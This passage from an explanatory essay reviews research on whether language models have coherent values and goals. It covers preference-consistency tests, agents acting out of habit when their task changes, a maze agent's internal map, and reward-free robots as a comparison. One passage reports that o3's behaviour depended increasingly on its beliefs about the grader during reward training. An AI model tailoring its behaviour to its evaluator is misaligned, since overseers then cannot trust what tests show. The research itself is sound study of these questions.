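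*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took 100 statements, many of them about moral or political outcomes, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A set of seven passed if the model chose each version at least as often as any less desirable one. On average, 59.5% of sets passed. Results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 did not improve steadily with size, but all three models did better when they could reason before answering.

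| GPT-5.4 model | Sets passed without reasoning | Sets passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A drop from 20 choices out of 20 to 19 is enough to fail the test, but a model that always gives the same answer passes even though it ignores the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of sets with a reliable upward trend, 58.0%. Some of its passes may therefore reflect fixed answers instead of finely ordered values.

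Ajayi and colleagues also tested GLM-4.5 before and after its later training. The pretrained version passed only 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which used the pretrained model's exact probabilities. These leave almost no ties, so even a tiny dip would count as a failure. Yet the pretrained model's choices moved reliably in the right direction in 87.4% of sets, which suggests that pretraining had already taught it roughly which outcomes people consider better.

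A model can have values and still make circular choices. Suppose it holds three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each consistent on its own, and uses one at random for each choice. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so its combined choices are circular.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices of seven open-weight models better than a single ranking. In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers suggest that models absorb and imitate the many points of view of the people who wrote their training text and the people who rate their responses. But it took the equivalent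 of almost five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations. Cities have only one correct order by population, so a mixture of rankings can also come from confusion about facts.

The coherence of a model's choices seems to depend heavily on the subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly perfect consistency in choices between investments, where textbooks offer standard ways of weighing risk against return. Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least coherent on personal freedom and religion, subjects on which people disagree. We would expect both results if the models were imitating human writing. Even perfectly coherent answers would not establish that a model has a goal, just as perfect play did not establish that the tic-tac-toe program with the table had one.

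### Following the task or following the context

Changing only the task is a better test, and resembles the devaluation experiments with rats. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took moments from the middle of agents' work in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the agent it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. In the household, the rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when it left a choice open.

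This could be habit, but a sensible person who took over from a colleague holding a book beside a shelf might also guess what the colleague was doing and finish it. To separate the two explanations, Jingyu Liu and colleagues also gave agents a clear new task for which the next step of the old task was wrong. Open models took the old step more often as they were fine-tuned on demonstrations. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

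That is good evidence of habit, because the action stayed the same when the task changed. The cause may resemble that of goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, because in these demonstrations the obvious next step was usually also what the task required. The researchers reduced the problem with a penalty that kept the model's predictions sensitive to the task. For one model with eight billion parameters, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The fine-tuned models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these results how often a leading commercial model would ignore a new task.

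### A navigating agent and its internal map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study that found an attraction to useless keys, also compared an agent's behaviour with its internal representations. GPT-OSS-20B received a maze as text and had to reach a marked square. Its moves were the best available about 87% of the time, averaged over five maze sizes. It did no worse when the researchers rotated or reflected the maze, which is evidence against a fixed habit of moving in certain directions.

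The agent was measurably drawn to the keys. When a maze contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time.

The researchers then trained a small network to predict what was in each square from the agent's internal activity. The resulting map was blurry, but it usually put the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. Of the agent's moves, 82.5% were the best ones on this map, including 57.9% of those that were mistakes in the real maze. Many mistakes therefore look like competent navigation with a poor map, much as the single-goal agent's detours could reflect a mistaken belief about where its goal was.

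This is suggestive, but the real maze predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the internal map did. Often two of the four directions are equally good, so some of the mistakes would match the map by chance. The evidence that the map controls behaviour is weaker still. The agent's moves changed only when the researchers altered the internal activity in every layer at once, whereas replacing a single vector redirected Bastankhah and colleagues' maze agent. Because the prompt supplied the goal, the study can show that a language model adopts a goal from its instructions, as a goal-conditioned policy does, but not that it formed one in training.

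### Are reward-free agents a clean model or a poor guide?

Reward-free agents are useful as a model because they learn without human text, demonstrations or rewards. If a language-model agent protects its budget, the behaviour could come from any of these or from the prompt, and nobody can remove all four and run the experiment again. If the simulated four-legged robot passed the proposed devaluation test, researchers would have good evidence that a purpose can form without anyone demonstrating or rewarding it. They could then look for the representation responsible. Behavioural selection should also apply to both kinds of system.

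Critics can reply that this cleanness makes the robots a poor guide. A robot has to discover by trial and error that food is useful, whereas a language model begins its later training with concepts of money, promotion and death, and with countless descriptions of people who care about them. Training with rewards then selects among motives that the model can already represent. The goals that form most easily may therefore be quite different in robots and language models. A language model can also read about what it is and start behaving accordingly, which a robot can't do.

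The evidence so far mostly favours the critics on which goals a language-model agent will have. Leanings from pretraining persist, and changing the prompt seems to matter a great deal. But in Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3, the effect of beliefs about the grader grew sharply during training with rewards. Imitation learned in pretraining would not produce that growth by itself, and neither would any process found in reward-free agents.

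An experiment could separate imitation from learning by doing. Researchers could record thousands of episodes of a trained robot arm moving its block, and train a second network only to predict what the arm does next. Like a pretrained language model, this network would have learned from records of purposeful behaviour without ever acting. The researchers could then move the bin and let each network control the arm, with the same view of the bin's new position. If the original network takes the block to the new position and the imitator takes it to the old one, the imitator has copied the movements but not the goal. If both take it to the new position, imitation can also pass on goal-directed behaviour.
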